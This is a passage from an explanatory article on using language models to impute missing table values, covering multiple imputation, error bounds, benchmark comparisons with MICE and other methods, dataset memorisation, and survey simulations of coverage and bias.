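They prove that if a model's errors stay within a margin $\delta$, the equation that determines the regression estimate can be off by at most a constant times $\delta$. They also prove that for any $\delta$ above zero, some pattern of errors within the margin still changes the result, because the margin limits how large the errors are but not which records they fall on. A model is therefore safe to use in every possible analysis only if $\delta$ is zero, so that its labels match the reference labels everywhere.

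For yes-or-no labels, the closest equivalent to such a promise is a minimum accuracy. Suppose two branches have 5,000 applicants each, the true share of yes labels is 5% in one and 15% in the other, and the vendor guarantees 94.75% accuracy over all 10,000. Up to 525 labels can then be wrong, and each wrong label changes the measured gap between the branches by 0.02 points. The true gap is 10 points, but the guarantee allows a measured gap anywhere from −0.5 to 20.5 points, with the extremes occurring when all 525 errors shift it in the same direction.

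Real errors seldom follow this worst-case pattern. An analyst with a single question also needs a weaker condition than Ludwig and colleagues', namely that the errors are unrelated to the predictors in that one regression. A tight bound on the error can be good enough in practice. At 99.9% accuracy, the gap in this example could be off by at most 0.2 points, which would hardly matter to the lender.

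It is hard to know whether a bound holds for the table at hand. Ludwig and colleagues argue that a high score on a public benchmark does not establish this, because a model's performance can vary unpredictably between tasks that look alike to people. Several of their examples come from older models that newer ones outperform, such as one that could solve a formula but not a slight variation of it. The proof doesn't depend on those examples and applies to any model that still makes errors. An analyst without reference labels for at least some of the records cannot tell where the errors fall.

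### Why one value per cell overstates certainty

Filled-in values can also make a result look more certain than it is, even when they are right on average. If the lender fills in 47,000 for applicant B's missing income, the regression treats it like an income that B reported. Another plausible value, say 41,000, would have given a slightly different result, but the standard error doesn't reflect this. According to *Missing data in ecology*, a review of the field's methods, standard errors tend to be too small when a table is filled in only once, whatever the imputation method.

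Multiple imputation addresses this by using several completed tables instead of one. The analyst runs the same analysis on every table and averages the estimates. Rubin's rule gives the variance of that average, which Austin, White and colleagues (2021), in *Missing Data in Clinical Research*, set out as

$$T = W + \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)B.$$

Here $m$ is the number of completed tables. $W$ is the average of the squared standard errors from the separate analyses, and it measures sampling uncertainty. $B$ is the variance of the $m$ estimates around their average, and it measures how much the estimate depends on the values filled in. Van Buuren explains in *Why and when multiple imputation works* that the extra $B/m$ is there because the average comes from a limited number of tables.

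Suppose the lender creates five completed tables and finds that $W$ = 0.0016 and $B$ = 0.0009. Then

$$T = 0.0016 + 1.2 \times 0.0009 = 0.00268,$$

and the standard error is the square root of this, 0.052. An analyst with only one of the tables would typically report the square root of 0.0016, which is 0.040. The difference can decide what the lender concludes. If the estimated effect is 0.09, an interval of two standard errors on either side runs from 0.01 to 0.17 in the single-table analysis, which excludes zero. The pooled interval runs from −0.01 to 0.19, which does not.

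An analyst with only one table cannot repair this afterwards, because calculating $B$ takes at least two estimates. Austin and colleagues report that 20 to 100 tables are now common, though statisticians once thought three to five were usually enough. A language model might therefore have to fill every gap 20 to 100 times. If the model instead returns a probability for each permitted answer, most of this repetition is unnecessary, because a script can draw as many values as needed from one reply.

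Rubin's rule works only if the draws vary as much as the real uncertainty requires. MICE, the older chained-equations method, randomly shifts its regression coefficients before each round of draws, because it estimated them from limited data and they might be wrong. A language model's parameters stay the same from one draw to the next. As Holtdirk and colleagues acknowledge, its repeated answers therefore leave out the uncertainty about the imputation model itself, and the pooled variance can be too small.

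A temperature near zero makes this worse, because the draws barely differ. $B$ is then close to zero and the rule adds almost nothing, even when the model has little information. The rule also does not correct bias. If low earners left the income question blank and all five draws are too high, the five tables will agree and still be wrong.

### Thresholds, rankings and reuse

Many decisions depend on a cut-off, and an error changes such a decision only if it moves a record across the cut-off. If a lender requires an income of 45,000, filling in 47,000 for someone who earns 44,000 turns a refusal into an approval. Filling in 90,000 for someone who earns 60,000 changes nothing, although the error is ten times as large. The average size of the errors in a column is therefore a poor guide to the number of wrong decisions, which depends on how many records are close to the cut-off.

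A cut-off can also do harm earlier, when a script converts probabilities into labels. If a model gives each of 100 applicants a 40% chance of belonging to some group, the best estimate is that 40 of them do. A script that assigns the label only above 50% would count none. Xin and colleagues cite work that found estimates of racial disparity were highly sensitive to this cut-off.

Errors in official statistics affect public spending in a similar way. Steed and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy*, examined education policies in the United States that distribute money using census data. They found that ordinary statistical error misdirects some of the money, which particularly harms marginalised groups, and that reforming the policies could reduce the unequal effects. Cui, Gong and colleagues, in a *Technical Comment* on the paper, criticise the estimator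 behind these results but agree that data quality affects the decisions. The effect of an error also depends on the payment rule. If payments rise gradually with a measured rate, a small error makes a payment slightly wrong, but under a rule with a cut-off it can cause the loss of the whole sum.

Groups that rank highest on a measured rate tend to be there partly because of errors. Suppose the lender has 100 branches with 100 files each, all with an underlying false-statement rate of 5%, and the model works equally well at every branch. The average measured rate is again 9.25%, but the highest-ranked branch will typically show about 17% by chance. Part of that excess comes from which applicants the branch happened to receive, and part from which files the model happened to get wrong. An auditor who visits that branch because of its rank will probably find nothing unusual.

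Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Choosing the best performer biases its observed performance upwards, so standard measures of uncertainty no longer apply to it (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024, *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*). *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates the error in the winner's estimated value from the loss caused by picking the wrong winner, and finds that the best correction depends on which of these the decision-maker cares about. More files per branch would reduce the effect of luck, but would not help if the model consistently misread the notes from one branch. That branch would still rank too high or too low every time.

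People often reuse a filled-in column for analyses it wasn't made for. Suppose the lender's risk team fills in missing incomes from age and education, and a year later another team uses the table to compare incomes between two regions. The true difference is 5,000, the regions have the same mix of ages and education, and 40% of the incomes in each are filled in. Because the risk team didn't use region to fill in those incomes, they don't differ between the regions on average, and the overall gap comes out at 3,000. Austin and colleagues warn that filling in values without using a variable that the later analysis needs usually biases its results, and that leaving out that analysis's outcome usually biases them towards zero.

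Filling in missing values can also exaggerate the relations between columns. Austin and colleagues point out that this happens when each gap is filled with a single prediction from a regression, because the filled-in values follow the regression more closely than real ones do. A language model that fills in incomes from job titles could have the same effect. An analyst who later studies how income varies by occupation would partly be measuring the pattern the model used to fill in the incomes.

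Van Buuren recommends that whoever fills in the values should state whether the values are suitable for a single analysis, for one project or for general use. This matters because the analyst may never meet the person who filled them in. *Bootstrap inference for multiple imputation under uncongeniality and misspecification* formally treats the two as separate people, and the person who filled in the values may have had information that the analyst never receives.

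Prediction is the use least likely to be harmed by an error in a column. In experiments on older imputation methods, *Imputation for prediction* (2024) found that large gains in imputation accuracy brought only small gains in the accuracy of the final predictions. The benefit was even smaller when the predictive model was flexible or had a column marking which values had been missing. A predictive model can work without the true income if the filled-in one is related to the outcome in a stable way. If every filled-in income is 20% too high, a flexible model that can distinguish filled-in incomes from the rest can learn to adjust for it. The adjustment stops working if the errors change after the lender has trained its predictive model, for instance because a vendor replaces the language model that fills in the column.

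## How accurate the imputed values are: benchmark experiments

In March 2026, Mangussi and colleagues published a test of how closely imputation methods recover deleted values. They tested five language models, Gemini 3.0 Flash, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Devstral 2, MiMo-V2-Flash and GPT-4.1 Nano, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The other six methods were nearest neighbours, MICE, missForest, TabPFN, SoftImpute (which assumes that a few underlying patterns explain most of a table) and SAEI, a neural network that learns to reconstruct incomplete rows.

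The researchers used 20 public datasets with between 80 and 6,172 rows, mostly about health, education, finance and criminal justice. They also randomly generated nine tables whose columns have no real-world meaning. They deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of the values under MCAR, MAR or MNAR, giving nine conditions. The language models processed each table in windows of 40 rows by 10 columns.

### The error measure

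The score is the *normalised root mean square error* (NRMSE):

$$\text{NRMSE} = \frac{1}{R}\sqrt{\frac{e_1^2 + e_2^2 + \dots + e_N^2}{N}}$$

Here $e_1$ to $e_N$ are the errors (each filled-in value minus the true one), $N$ is the number of values compared, and $R$ is the column's range (its highest value minus its lowest). Suppose a method fills in three incomes and misses by 2,000, 2,000 and 10,000. The squared errors average 36 million, and the square root of that is 6,000. If the column's range is 60,000, the NRMSE is 6,000 divided by 60,000, or 0.10. The 6,000 is higher than the average miss of about 4,700 because squaring gives the large miss more weight.

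What counts as a good score depends on the column. If values are spread evenly over the range, filling every gap with the midpoint scores about 0.29. In a yes-or-no column coded 0 and 1, with equal numbers of each, filling in 0.5 scores 0.50. If most values cluster near the middle, filling in the average can score well below 0.29. Mangussi and colleagues didn't include mean imputation in their comparison, so their scores don't show how much any method improves on it.

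A model's accuracy can hide a failure if it isn't compared with a simple baseline. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, re-examined Tabula-8B, a language model trained on tables to predict one column from the others. On a stroke dataset it was 94.9% accurate, the same as always predicting the most common answer. It did no better than that baseline on 65 of 165 datasets.

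### Public and synthetic tables

On the public datasets, with 20% of values missing completely at random, Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 0.185 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.188 (lower is better). The older methods did worse, with missForest at 0.242 and MICE at 0.292. The next table averages the scores over the three deletion rates.

| Method | Public, MCAR | Public, MAR | Public, MNAR | Synthetic, MCAR | Synthetic, MAR | Synthetic, MNAR |
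|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.169 | 0.215 | 0.322 | 0.208 | 0.239 | 0.422 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.358 | 0.225 | 0.257 | 0.433 |
| missForest | 0.217 | 0.253 | 0.437 | 0.188 | 0.224 | 0.425 |
| MICE | 0.226 | 0.245 | 0.447 | 0.169 | 0.160 | 0.429 |

Both language models outperform every classical method in every public column, and the researchers' tests found the differences statistically significant. On the synthetic tables, MICE performs best under MCAR and MAR, while the four methods perform almost the same under MNAR.

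The advantage on public data also grew as more values went missing. Under MCAR, MICE's error rose from 0.174 at 5% missing to 0.292 at 20%, while Gemini's rose only from 0.150 to 0.185. MNAR was the hardest case for every method, and even Gemini had an error of 0.308 at 20% missing. In an income column with a range of 60,000, that is an error of about 18,500.

The synthetic results are less clear-cut than the averages suggest. Under MAR, MICE's scores vary by 0.146 around an average of 0.160, so MICE must have been nearly perfect on some tables and poor on others. The language models' scores vary by similar amounts. One possible reason for this variation is that Mangussi and colleagues varied a generator setting that duplicates columns. If one column copies another, a regression can recover a missing value exactly from the copy.

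The language models also worked from at most 40 rows at a time, whereas a method such as MICE can learn from hundreds. This may partly explain why the language models did worse on synthetic data, where the rows in the prompt were their only source of information. They had the same limit on public data but did better than the other methods, so they must have used information from outside the prompt.

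### Where the language models won

For each public dataset and condition, Mangussi and colleagues also show whether at least one of the five language models beat the traditional methods. This criterion is generous to the language models, because an analyst has to choose one before knowing which will do best. At least one model beat the traditional methods in each of the nine conditions on seven datasets, including Iris, Wine and Cleveland heart disease, but none did in any condition on Hepatitis or Breast Cancer Wisconsin.

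Language models did poorly on German Credit, a table of 1,000 borrowers, and on both COMPAS tables of criminal reoffending, but they won in some settings. The researchers' text also describes these three tables as consistent defeats. In their results table, however, a language model won on German Credit under MNAR at all three deletion rates. One also won on the smaller COMPAS table under MNAR at 5% and 20%, and on the larger one under MNAR at 10% and MAR at 20%.

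Results on the other datasets don't fit the researchers' explanation that the weak results on German Credit and COMPAS come from the large number of columns. German Credit has 21 columns, but a language model won every time on the Parkinson's disease table, which has 23. A cervical cancer table and Breast Cancer Wisconsin both have 32 columns, but a language model won in eight conditions on the first and none on the second. The researchers attribute the Breast Cancer Wisconsin result to splitting the table into nine windows per test part, but a language model won in seven conditions on one of the student datasets, which needed 20 windows.

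### Knowing the field and remembering the row

Mangussi and colleagues attribute the contrast between public and synthetic data to what the models learned in training. The models may have learned general medical relationships, which would let them estimate a patient's blood pressure from age and diagnosis even for a hospital whose records were not in the training data. Or they may have memorised public datasets such as the Cleveland heart dataset, which would let them reproduce the missing numbers there but would not help with anyone else's table. The lender would benefit only from the first kind of learning, such as knowledge of what people in B's job earn.

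The experiment can't separate the effect of memorised rows from the effect of knowledge of the field. The synthetic tables remove both, so a worse score on them could come from losing either. The researchers chose the public datasets by asking Gemini, one of the models they were comparing, to suggest 20, because a dataset the model suggests is likely to be in its training data. As a result, the benchmark has no obscure real tables to compare with the famous ones. The prompt also contained a dataset identifier, which was "Synthetic" for the generated tables, so for the public ones it apparently named the dataset.

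Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, tested older models directly for memorisation. In one test, the model receives a whole row except for one highly distinctive value, such as a measurement with many decimal places, and has to supply that value exactly. General knowledge of medicine or wine isn't enough to produce the exact digits, so a model that repeatedly succeeds was almost certainly trained on the table. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both passed this test on the Wine and Pima diabetes datasets, and GPT-4 could generate all of Iris and Wine. Mangussi and colleagues' benchmark includes Iris, Wine and Pima diabetes.

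Bordt and colleagues then measured how much memorisation helped. They gave the models four versions of each table and asked them to predict one column from the others, which is close to imputing it. These are GPT-4's accuracies on a memorised table of Titanic passengers and on a newer table of US incomes that it showed no sign of having memorised.

| Version of the table | Titanic | US incomes |
|---|---|---|
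| Original values, dataset named | 96% | 78% |
| A few unimportant digits changed | 82% | 78% |
| Columns reworded, values rounded, dataset not named | 80% | 77% |
| Column names removed, numbers rescaled | 65% | 57% |

Changing digits stops a row from matching the memorised one but keeps its meaning. This lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 14 points on the Titanic table and did not lower it on the incomes table. Removing the names and natural scales hides what the columns are about, and this lowered accuracy by 15 points on Titanic and 20 on incomes. GPT-4 was therefore using both memorised rows and knowledge of the field, but only knowledge of the field helped with a table it had not memorised. Titanic is an extreme case, since changing the format lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points across the memorised tables.

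Repeating the imputation benchmark with these four versions would show how much of Gemini's and Claude's lead would carry over to a new table. Until then, the evidence comes from other models and is mixed. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, hid cells in eight public datasets and asked open models to pick the right values from five options. They report signs of prior exposure for four of the datasets. Iris showed signs in four of the six models they list, while Pima diabetes showed none in any of them, although GPT-4 had memorised it. They count a model as exposed if it does significantly better than random guessing, but someone who knows the field could do that without having seen the data. They acknowledge that a negative result doesn't prove the model never saw the data.

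For German Credit, *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features For Tabular Data* (2024) reports that GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B failed all 25 attempts to complete a row and all 25 to supply a distinctive value. This is consistent with the language models' weak results on that dataset, but both models are small. Memorised rows probably raised the scores on Iris and Wine by an unknown amount. But exposure to a dataset doesn't guarantee a good result, because Breast Cancer Wisconsin is just as public and no language model scored best on it.

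### Hallucination and format checks

Mangussi and colleagues also tried to measure hallucination, which usually means fluent but false output. They measured how often the script had to fall back on column averages because a model's replies kept failing the format checks. The rate was 14.94% for GPT-4.1 Nano and zero for Gemini and Claude, and they conclude that those two showed no evidence of hallucination.

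A plausible wrong value still passes those checks, so the rate mainly measures whether a model follows instructions. On the synthetic tables, where the rate was measured, Gemini and Claude never needed the fallback but made larger errors than MICE under MCAR and MAR.

The researchers also conclude that hallucination is more likely when the data are unfamiliar, but they give failure rates only for the synthetic tables, so readers can't compare them with rates for familiar tables. The larger errors on synthetic data are better evidence that unfamiliar tables are harder, but they don't show that models invent values there in a way they don't elsewhere.

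### Schema-1

Erol, Pezzoli and Kelahmet (May 2026) report a much better score on the same 20 public datasets in *Data Language Models*. Their company, SchemaLabs, built the winning model, Schema-1, which reads tables directly instead of as text. It has 140 million parameters, far fewer than a leading language model, and was trained on 2 million synthetic and 307,000 real datasets. Its average NRMSE over the nine conditions is 0.163, compared with 0.235 for Gemini 3.0 Flash and 0.302 for missForest.

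Much of Schema-1's lead comes from the MNAR results. With 20% of values missing, Schema-1 scores 0.221 and Gemini 0.308 under MNAR, but the two are nearly equal under MCAR, at 0.179 and 0.185. Under MAR, Claude is slightly ahead of Schema-1, with 0.196 against 0.198.

The comparison also favours Schema-1. Erol and colleagues took the rival scores from Mangussi and colleagues' paper without rerunning those methods. They fine-tuned Schema-1 for the evaluation, while the language models were given only a prompt and a window of rows. A fairer test would give every method the same training rows and deleted cells to fill.

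The test data may also overlap with the training data. Erol and colleagues excluded the benchmark datasets from training by their identifiers, but public tables circulate in many copies, and this method can miss copies listed under other identifiers. Gorla and Puduppully found complete overlap of this kind in Tabula-8B's training data, and they warn that the same records can reappear under different column names, which standard duplicate checks miss.

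Schema-1's results on a separate prediction benchmark add to the concern. On a blood donation dataset, seven earlier systems scored between 0.71 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Schema-1 scored 0.94. The most likely reason such different systems scored about the same is that the columns don't contain enough information to predict more accurately. Schema-1's much higher score is a good reason to check whether test data leaked into its training before trusting its imputation scores, though it doesn't prove that this happened.

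Erol and colleagues expect Schema-1's lead to be larger on companies' private data, where language models have less knowledge to draw on. Mangussi and colleagues likewise conclude that the language models' advantage does not extend to private data. Both predictions are reasonable, but neither group tested its prediction on private tables.

### Later tests and newer models

An imputer trained only on generated tables cannot have memorised rows from real ones. In *One Pipeline, Many Transformers*, Feitelberg, Saha and colleagues (2025) trained such an imputer, TabImpute, on about 1.2 million tables and tested it on 42 real datasets with 11 patterns of missing values, nine of them forms of MNAR. Versions of TabImpute trained for a particular pattern beat 14 established methods on that pattern. An imputer can therefore do well on real tables without knowledge of the world, and a language model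 that beats MICE may not have beaten the best alternative.

Feitelberg and colleagues also found that the accuracy of earlier methods varied considerably from one pattern of missing values to another, so a single MNAR score is of limited use to an analyst. For example, Mangussi and colleagues made high values more likely to be missing, and their ranking might change for a survey in which low earners skip the income question.

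Jullian Parra, Catalan Cerezo and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Treatment Effect Estimation from Incomplete Healthcare Data*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, by having them write a program that fills the gaps rather than fill cells directly. A script hides some known values, runs the program, and scores how closely the program recovers them and how well it preserves each column's correlations with the treatment and the outcome. The model then proposes a revision, which the script keeps only if the score improves. Because the model supplies code, it has little opportunity to copy memorized rows, and an analyst can inspect the program and run it again.

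The main test added ten artificial health measurements to real Swiss patient records and deleted 30%, 50% or 80% of the values under MNAR. The programs GPT-5.4 wrote had the lowest cell-level error at all three rates, ahead of missForest. This is encouraging for newer models, particularly with so much data missing, but it is one dataset and doesn't show how well GPT-5.4 would fill in cells from a prompt.

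Jullian Parra and colleagues then applied the method to private records of 6,114 people with diabetes. The true values of the missing measurements are unknown, so they could not calculate the cell-level error and instead compared their final result with a clinical trial. They estimated that one class of drug led to 0.98 kg more weight loss than another, and the trial had found 1.06 kg. The agreement is weak evidence of accurate imputation, because the trial's confidence interval, 0.36 to 1.76 kg, is wide enough to include many other estimates.

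### What cell-level error leaves out

NRMSE squares each error, so an error counts the same whether the imputed value is too high or too low. A method that fills in every missing income 5,000 too high gets the same score as one that is 5,000 too high half the time and 5,000 too low the other half. The first method raises the average of the filled-in incomes by 5,000, while the second leaves it unchanged. The score also doesn't show whether the errors fall mainly on one group of applicants.

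NRMSE also gives better scores to methods that make people look too much alike. Suppose the incomes of applicants similar to B follow a bell curve around 50,000 with a standard deviation of 10,000, and the column's range is 100,000. Filling every gap with 50,000 gives an NRMSE of 0.10. Drawing each value at random from the same bell curve gives 0.14, because the draw and the true income both vary. But with 50,000 in every gap, none of these applicants appears to earn less than 45,000, when about 31% of them do. The random draws score worse but get that share about right.

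In the test with artificial health measurements, where Jullian Parra and colleagues knew the true treatment effect, the method with the most accurate cells did not give the best estimate of that effect when 50% of values were missing. GPT-5.4's program had the lowest cell-level error of the six methods but came fourth on the treatment effect. Repeating each patient's last recorded value had the highest cell-level error but gave the closest estimate, within 0.007 of the true −3.484. Luck may have played a part, since GPT-5.4's program gave the closest estimate at 30% and 80% missing. An estimate can also be close to the truth while its confidence interval is much too narrow, so Holtdirk and colleagues also measured coverage in their simulations on real surveys.

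## Whether analyses of imputed data reach the right conclusions: simulations on real surveys

The language models that Mangussi and colleagues tested on public tables recovered deleted values more accurately than MICE. But analysts usually use a completed table to estimate other things, such as how strongly two columns are related. Holtdirk and colleagues tested whether imputed data lead to correct estimates of this kind. They used language models and older methods to impute more than 5 million survey answers, then compared regression results with the known truth. The best language-model method came close to MICE but did not beat it.

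### One question, 500 respondents

The main comparison uses 140 opinion questions from 14 Pew Research Center surveys of US adults, on topics such as guns, privacy and race. For each question, the researchers keep only the respondents who answered it and gave all 12 background details, which include age, education, party and political ideology. They run a regression on this whole group to measure how strongly answers are related to ideology, and treat the resulting coefficient as the true value.

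They then draw 500 of these respondents at random, delete half of the answers to the opinion question and impute them. Most methods impute the missing answers five times. They run the regression on each completed table, pool the five results with Rubin's rule, and check how far the pooled estimate is from the true value and whether its 95% confidence interval contains that value.

They repeat this for five patterns of missing answers: one MCAR, two MAR and two MNAR. The MAR deletions depend on ideology and the MNAR deletions on the answer itself, with either high or low values more likely to be deleted. That makes 700 runs for each method.

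From each survey, the researchers picked the ten questions whose coefficients changed most when they deleted answers under MNAR and ignored the gaps, so most survey questions would be easier than these. But the test is easier than real work in one respect, because only one column has gaps.

### Coverage and error

Coverage should be about 0.95. The error is the median distance between the estimated and true coefficients, with both variables rescaled to a standard deviation of 1.

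| Method | Coverage, MCAR | Coverage, MAR | Coverage, MNAR | Error, MCAR | Error, MAR | Error, MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 answers, none deleted | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Deleting incomplete rows | 0.957 | 0.914 | 0.886 | 0.040 | 0.046 | 0.062 |
| Qwen3-30B, no examples | 0.636 | 0.596 | 0.682 | 0.064 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-120b, no examples | 0.763 | 0.651 | 0.778 | 0.045 | 0.064 | 0.049 |
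| Qwen3-30B, 100 similar respondents | 0.843 | 0.782 | 0.846 | 0.036 | 0.061 | 0.050 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 100 similar respondents | 0.906 | 0.882 | 0.875 | 0.035 | 0.044 | 0.048 |
| Most common answer among 10 similar respondents | 0.857 | 0.514 | 0.796 | 0.043 | 0.089 | 0.055 |
| MICE with predictive mean matching | 0.957 | 0.954 | 0.884 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 0.052 |
| TabPFN | 0.943 | 0.886 | 0.861 | 0.039 | 0.041 | 0.047 |

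Fan notes that real data are rarely MCAR, so the MAR and MNAR columns matter more. Under MAR, about one in 20 MICE intervals misses the true value, which is the intended rate. When gpt-oss-120b is given 100 similar respondents in the prompt, about one in eight misses. *Zero-shot* prompts give the model a person's background but nobody else's answers, and more than a third of the resulting intervals miss with either model.

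Including complete respondents in the prompt therefore helps a great deal. The language model's own contribution is less clear. The comparison method with the same retrieval but no language model reaches a coverage of only 0.51 under MAR, but some of that shortfall arises because it always copies the most common answer among the neighbours and fills in the table only once.

Outside knowledge should help most when data are missing not at random (MNAR). In that setting, gpt-oss-120b roughly matches MICE in coverage (0.875 against 0.884), mainly because MICE gets worse. The model's error is slightly lower, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

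None of the differences in error between this version of gpt-oss-120b and MICE is statistically significant. But the model's intervals are 16–27% narrower, and narrower intervals around equally accurate estimates miss the true value more often.

### Deleting the incomplete rows

Under MNAR, deleting the incomplete rows does surprisingly well, with about the same coverage as MICE, because deletion depends on the opinion answer, which is the predictor in the regression. Losing people with certain values of a predictor doesn't bias a linear regression as long as the true relation is a straight line. Under MAR, deletion depends on ideology, which is the outcome, and losing people because of their outcome can bias the coefficient.

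Under MNAR, both MICE and gpt-oss-120b with 100 similar respondents still had significantly lower errors than deletion. Imputation would probably have a larger advantage in an ordinary survey, where many columns have gaps. If ten columns were each missing 10% of their values independently, deletion would discard 65% of the rows.

### Topics, other surveys and cost

The language models did much worse on some topics than on others. MICE's coverage never fell below 0.86 on any of the 14 surveys. With 100 similar respondents, gpt-oss-120b's coverage fell to 0.76 on one survey and Qwen3-30B's to 0.50. The language models' coverage was lowest on the surveys about race in America and about gender and leadership.

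Holtdirk and colleagues repeated the simulation 100 times with Qwen3-30B for two questions, one from an area where the model did badly and one from an area where it did well. The first asked how being ambitious affects a woman's chances of getting a top executive job. With answers missing completely at random, only 19% of the model's intervals contained the true value, compared with 93% for MICE and 77% for filling every gap with the most common answer. The second question asked how often people come across altered videos or images, and 96% of the model's intervals contained the true value.

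The intervals were wide enough to account for the variation between samples, but they missed the true value because the model's estimates were repeatedly off in the same direction.

Smaller tests, with ten questions each, also used German election surveys from 2021 and 2025 and a US health survey from 2024. MICE had coverage of at least 0.96 on all three. gpt-oss-120b had coverage of only 0.78 on both German surveys but did about as well as the older methods on the health survey. The health data came out after the model's training ended, so the model could not have memorised them. On two later Pew surveys about US politics, both language models did clearly worse than MICE.

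Language models also take far longer to run. Imputing one question for 500 respondents took the older methods between 1 and 7 seconds, mostly on a laptop. With 100 similar respondents in each prompt, gpt-oss-120b took about 15 minutes on specialised graphics processors. Holtdirk and colleagues recommend MICE as the default. They suggest using language models to propose ways in which the missing answers might differ from the observed ones, so that analysts can check whether their results would still hold.

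All six language models in the study are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and run them, and the largest has 120 billion parameters. The researchers chose open-weight models because survey data are often sensitive, and these models let the data stay on local machines. Stronger commercial models might do better. Coverage under MAR was 0.78 with Qwen3-30B and 0.88 with gpt-oss-120b, so the results depend on the model.

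The closest evidence on a newer commercial model comes from imputation programs that GPT-5.4 wrote for Jullian Parra and colleagues. The programs had the best average rank of six methods (2.38, versus 3.75 for missForest). This ranking combines the accuracy of individual cells with the quality of the final estimates.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Suppose 100 conservatives and 100 liberals skip a yes-or-no question. If they had answered, 60% of the conservatives and 40% of the liberals would have said yes, a gap of 20 points. An imputer that uses only their ideology and always picks the most likely answer fills in "yes" for every conservative and "no" for every liberal. It is right 60% of the time, but the gap in the imputed answers is 100 points. An imputer that draws answers at random with the correct probabilities is right only 52% of the time, but the gap in its answers is 20 points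 on average.

Picking the most likely answer for each person can also remove a gap between groups. If the true shares answering "yes" were 70% and 60%, everyone would be assigned "yes" and the 10-point difference would disappear. In both cases the more accurate imputer gives the worse estimate, because it removes the variation among people who have the same recorded characteristics.

Researchers tested TabPFN on real survey answers, changing only how they turned its probabilities into answers. On the survey they used for tuning, drawing answers at random from those probabilities gave a coverage of 0.90, while always taking the most likely answer gave 0.42.

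They then tested whether accuracy scores could at least identify the better prompting methods. They ranked 84 ways of prompting Qwen3-30B by two prediction scores, accuracy and *macro-F1* (which gives each answer option equal weight), and then by the error and coverage of the regression results. A *rank correlation* is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations between the prediction rankings and the regression rankings were at most 0.32. Chance variation alone doesn't explain such low correlations, because ranking the methods by the same regression measure on two halves of the data gave correlations of 0.58 to 0.69.

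The smaller Qwen3-8B was an exception. Its prediction scores had correlations of 0.30 to 0.67 with the ranking by error and 0.13 to 0.53 with the ranking by coverage, about as high as they could be given chance variation. Part of the difference may come from the prompt that asks for a probability for each answer. With Qwen3-30B, this prompt gave some of the best regression results, but drawing answers from the stated probabilities lowers accuracy. The prompt worked less well with Qwen3-8B, so accuracy and good regression results conflicted less.

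Across ten imputation methods, macro-F1 and regression error gave similar rankings under MAR, with a correlation of 0.83, but not under MNAR, where the correlation was 0.01. Both correlations are rough because they rest on only ten methods.

Checking the overall mix of answers, like checking individual ones, can miss poor coverage. *Total variation distance* measures how far the imputed shares are from the true ones. If 60% of people would have said yes and the imputed figure is 70%, the distance is 0.10. Under MNAR, zero-shot prompting did best on this measure but had among the worst coverage. It doesn't learn from the distorted sample of remaining answers, so it can get the overall shares right while assigning answers to the wrong people.

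### When prediction is the goal

A method can still be useful for its predictions. In *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023, revised May 2026), Kim and Lee report a clear advantage over MICE on the General Social Survey, a survey of US opinion. Their data cover 68,846 respondents and 3,699 questions from 1972 to 2021. Most questions appear in only one or two years, so most of the table is empty.

Their design uses Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023, to turn the wording of each question into an embedding. A separate network learns an embedding for each respondent and each survey year, then combines these with the question embedding to estimate the probability that the respondent agrees. Training doesn't change Alpaca, so this counts as fine-tuning only in a broad sense.

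Kim and Lee mainly score the model by AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen "yes" a higher probability than a randomly chosen "no". Guessing scores 0.5. For scattered missing answers, the model scored 0.868, only slightly better than matrix factorisation (0.856), which finds patterns in the answers without a language model. The model beat both matrix factorisation and MICE under MCAR, MAR and MNAR.

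The model did much better than MICE when a question was missing for an entire year, scoring 0.862 against 0.727. For example, the survey included one question about same-sex marriage only from 2006 to 2018, and the model's estimates for earlier years closely follow polls by other organisations. The model did much worse on questions with no answers in the training data, where only 17.5% of its estimated shares came within five percentage points of the true ones.

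Kim and Lee's revised paper compares predicted and actual shares of agreement and finds them within three points of each other in 74% of cases for scattered gaps. Holtdirk and colleagues are therefore too harsh when they object that Kim and Lee measure prediction accuracy without evaluating distributions. They also object that Kim and Lee don't evaluate uncertainty, and the revised paper still doesn't test regression coefficients or confidence intervals. Kim and Lee also find that their model understates how much people differ within most demographic groups, an error that can distort a regression.

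Better imputation adds only a little accuracy when the imputed values go into another predictive model. *Imputation for prediction* (Le Morvan and Varoquaux) combined four older imputation methods with three predictive models on 19 datasets. It measured both steps by $R^2$, the share of variation that a method accounts for. Raising the $R^2$ of the imputation by 0.1 typically raised the $R^2$ of the final prediction by 0.01 or less. For XGBoost, the strongest of the three predictive models, switching from the worst imputation method to the best would add less than 0.01 to the $R^2$ of the prediction.

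They deleted values completely at random, which should favour sophisticated imputation. When they instead made high values more likely to be deleted, better imputation slightly worsened the predictions of the two stronger models on average, unless the models also had a column marking which values were missing. A likely reason is that mean imputation makes missing values easy to recognise. If a lender fills every missing income with 41,000, a flexible model can learn that exactly 41,000 means "missing" and how often such applicants default. More realistic values make those applicants harder to distinguish from applicants whose income is known.

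The same trace harms estimation. An analyst comparing incomes between regions would treat every 41,000 in the column as a real income. The lender can also test its predictive model later by checking who repaid, but no later event shows the analyst the true difference in income. A method that works well for the lender's predictions can therefore be a bad choice for the analyst, and neither would find this out from the imputation accuracy alone.

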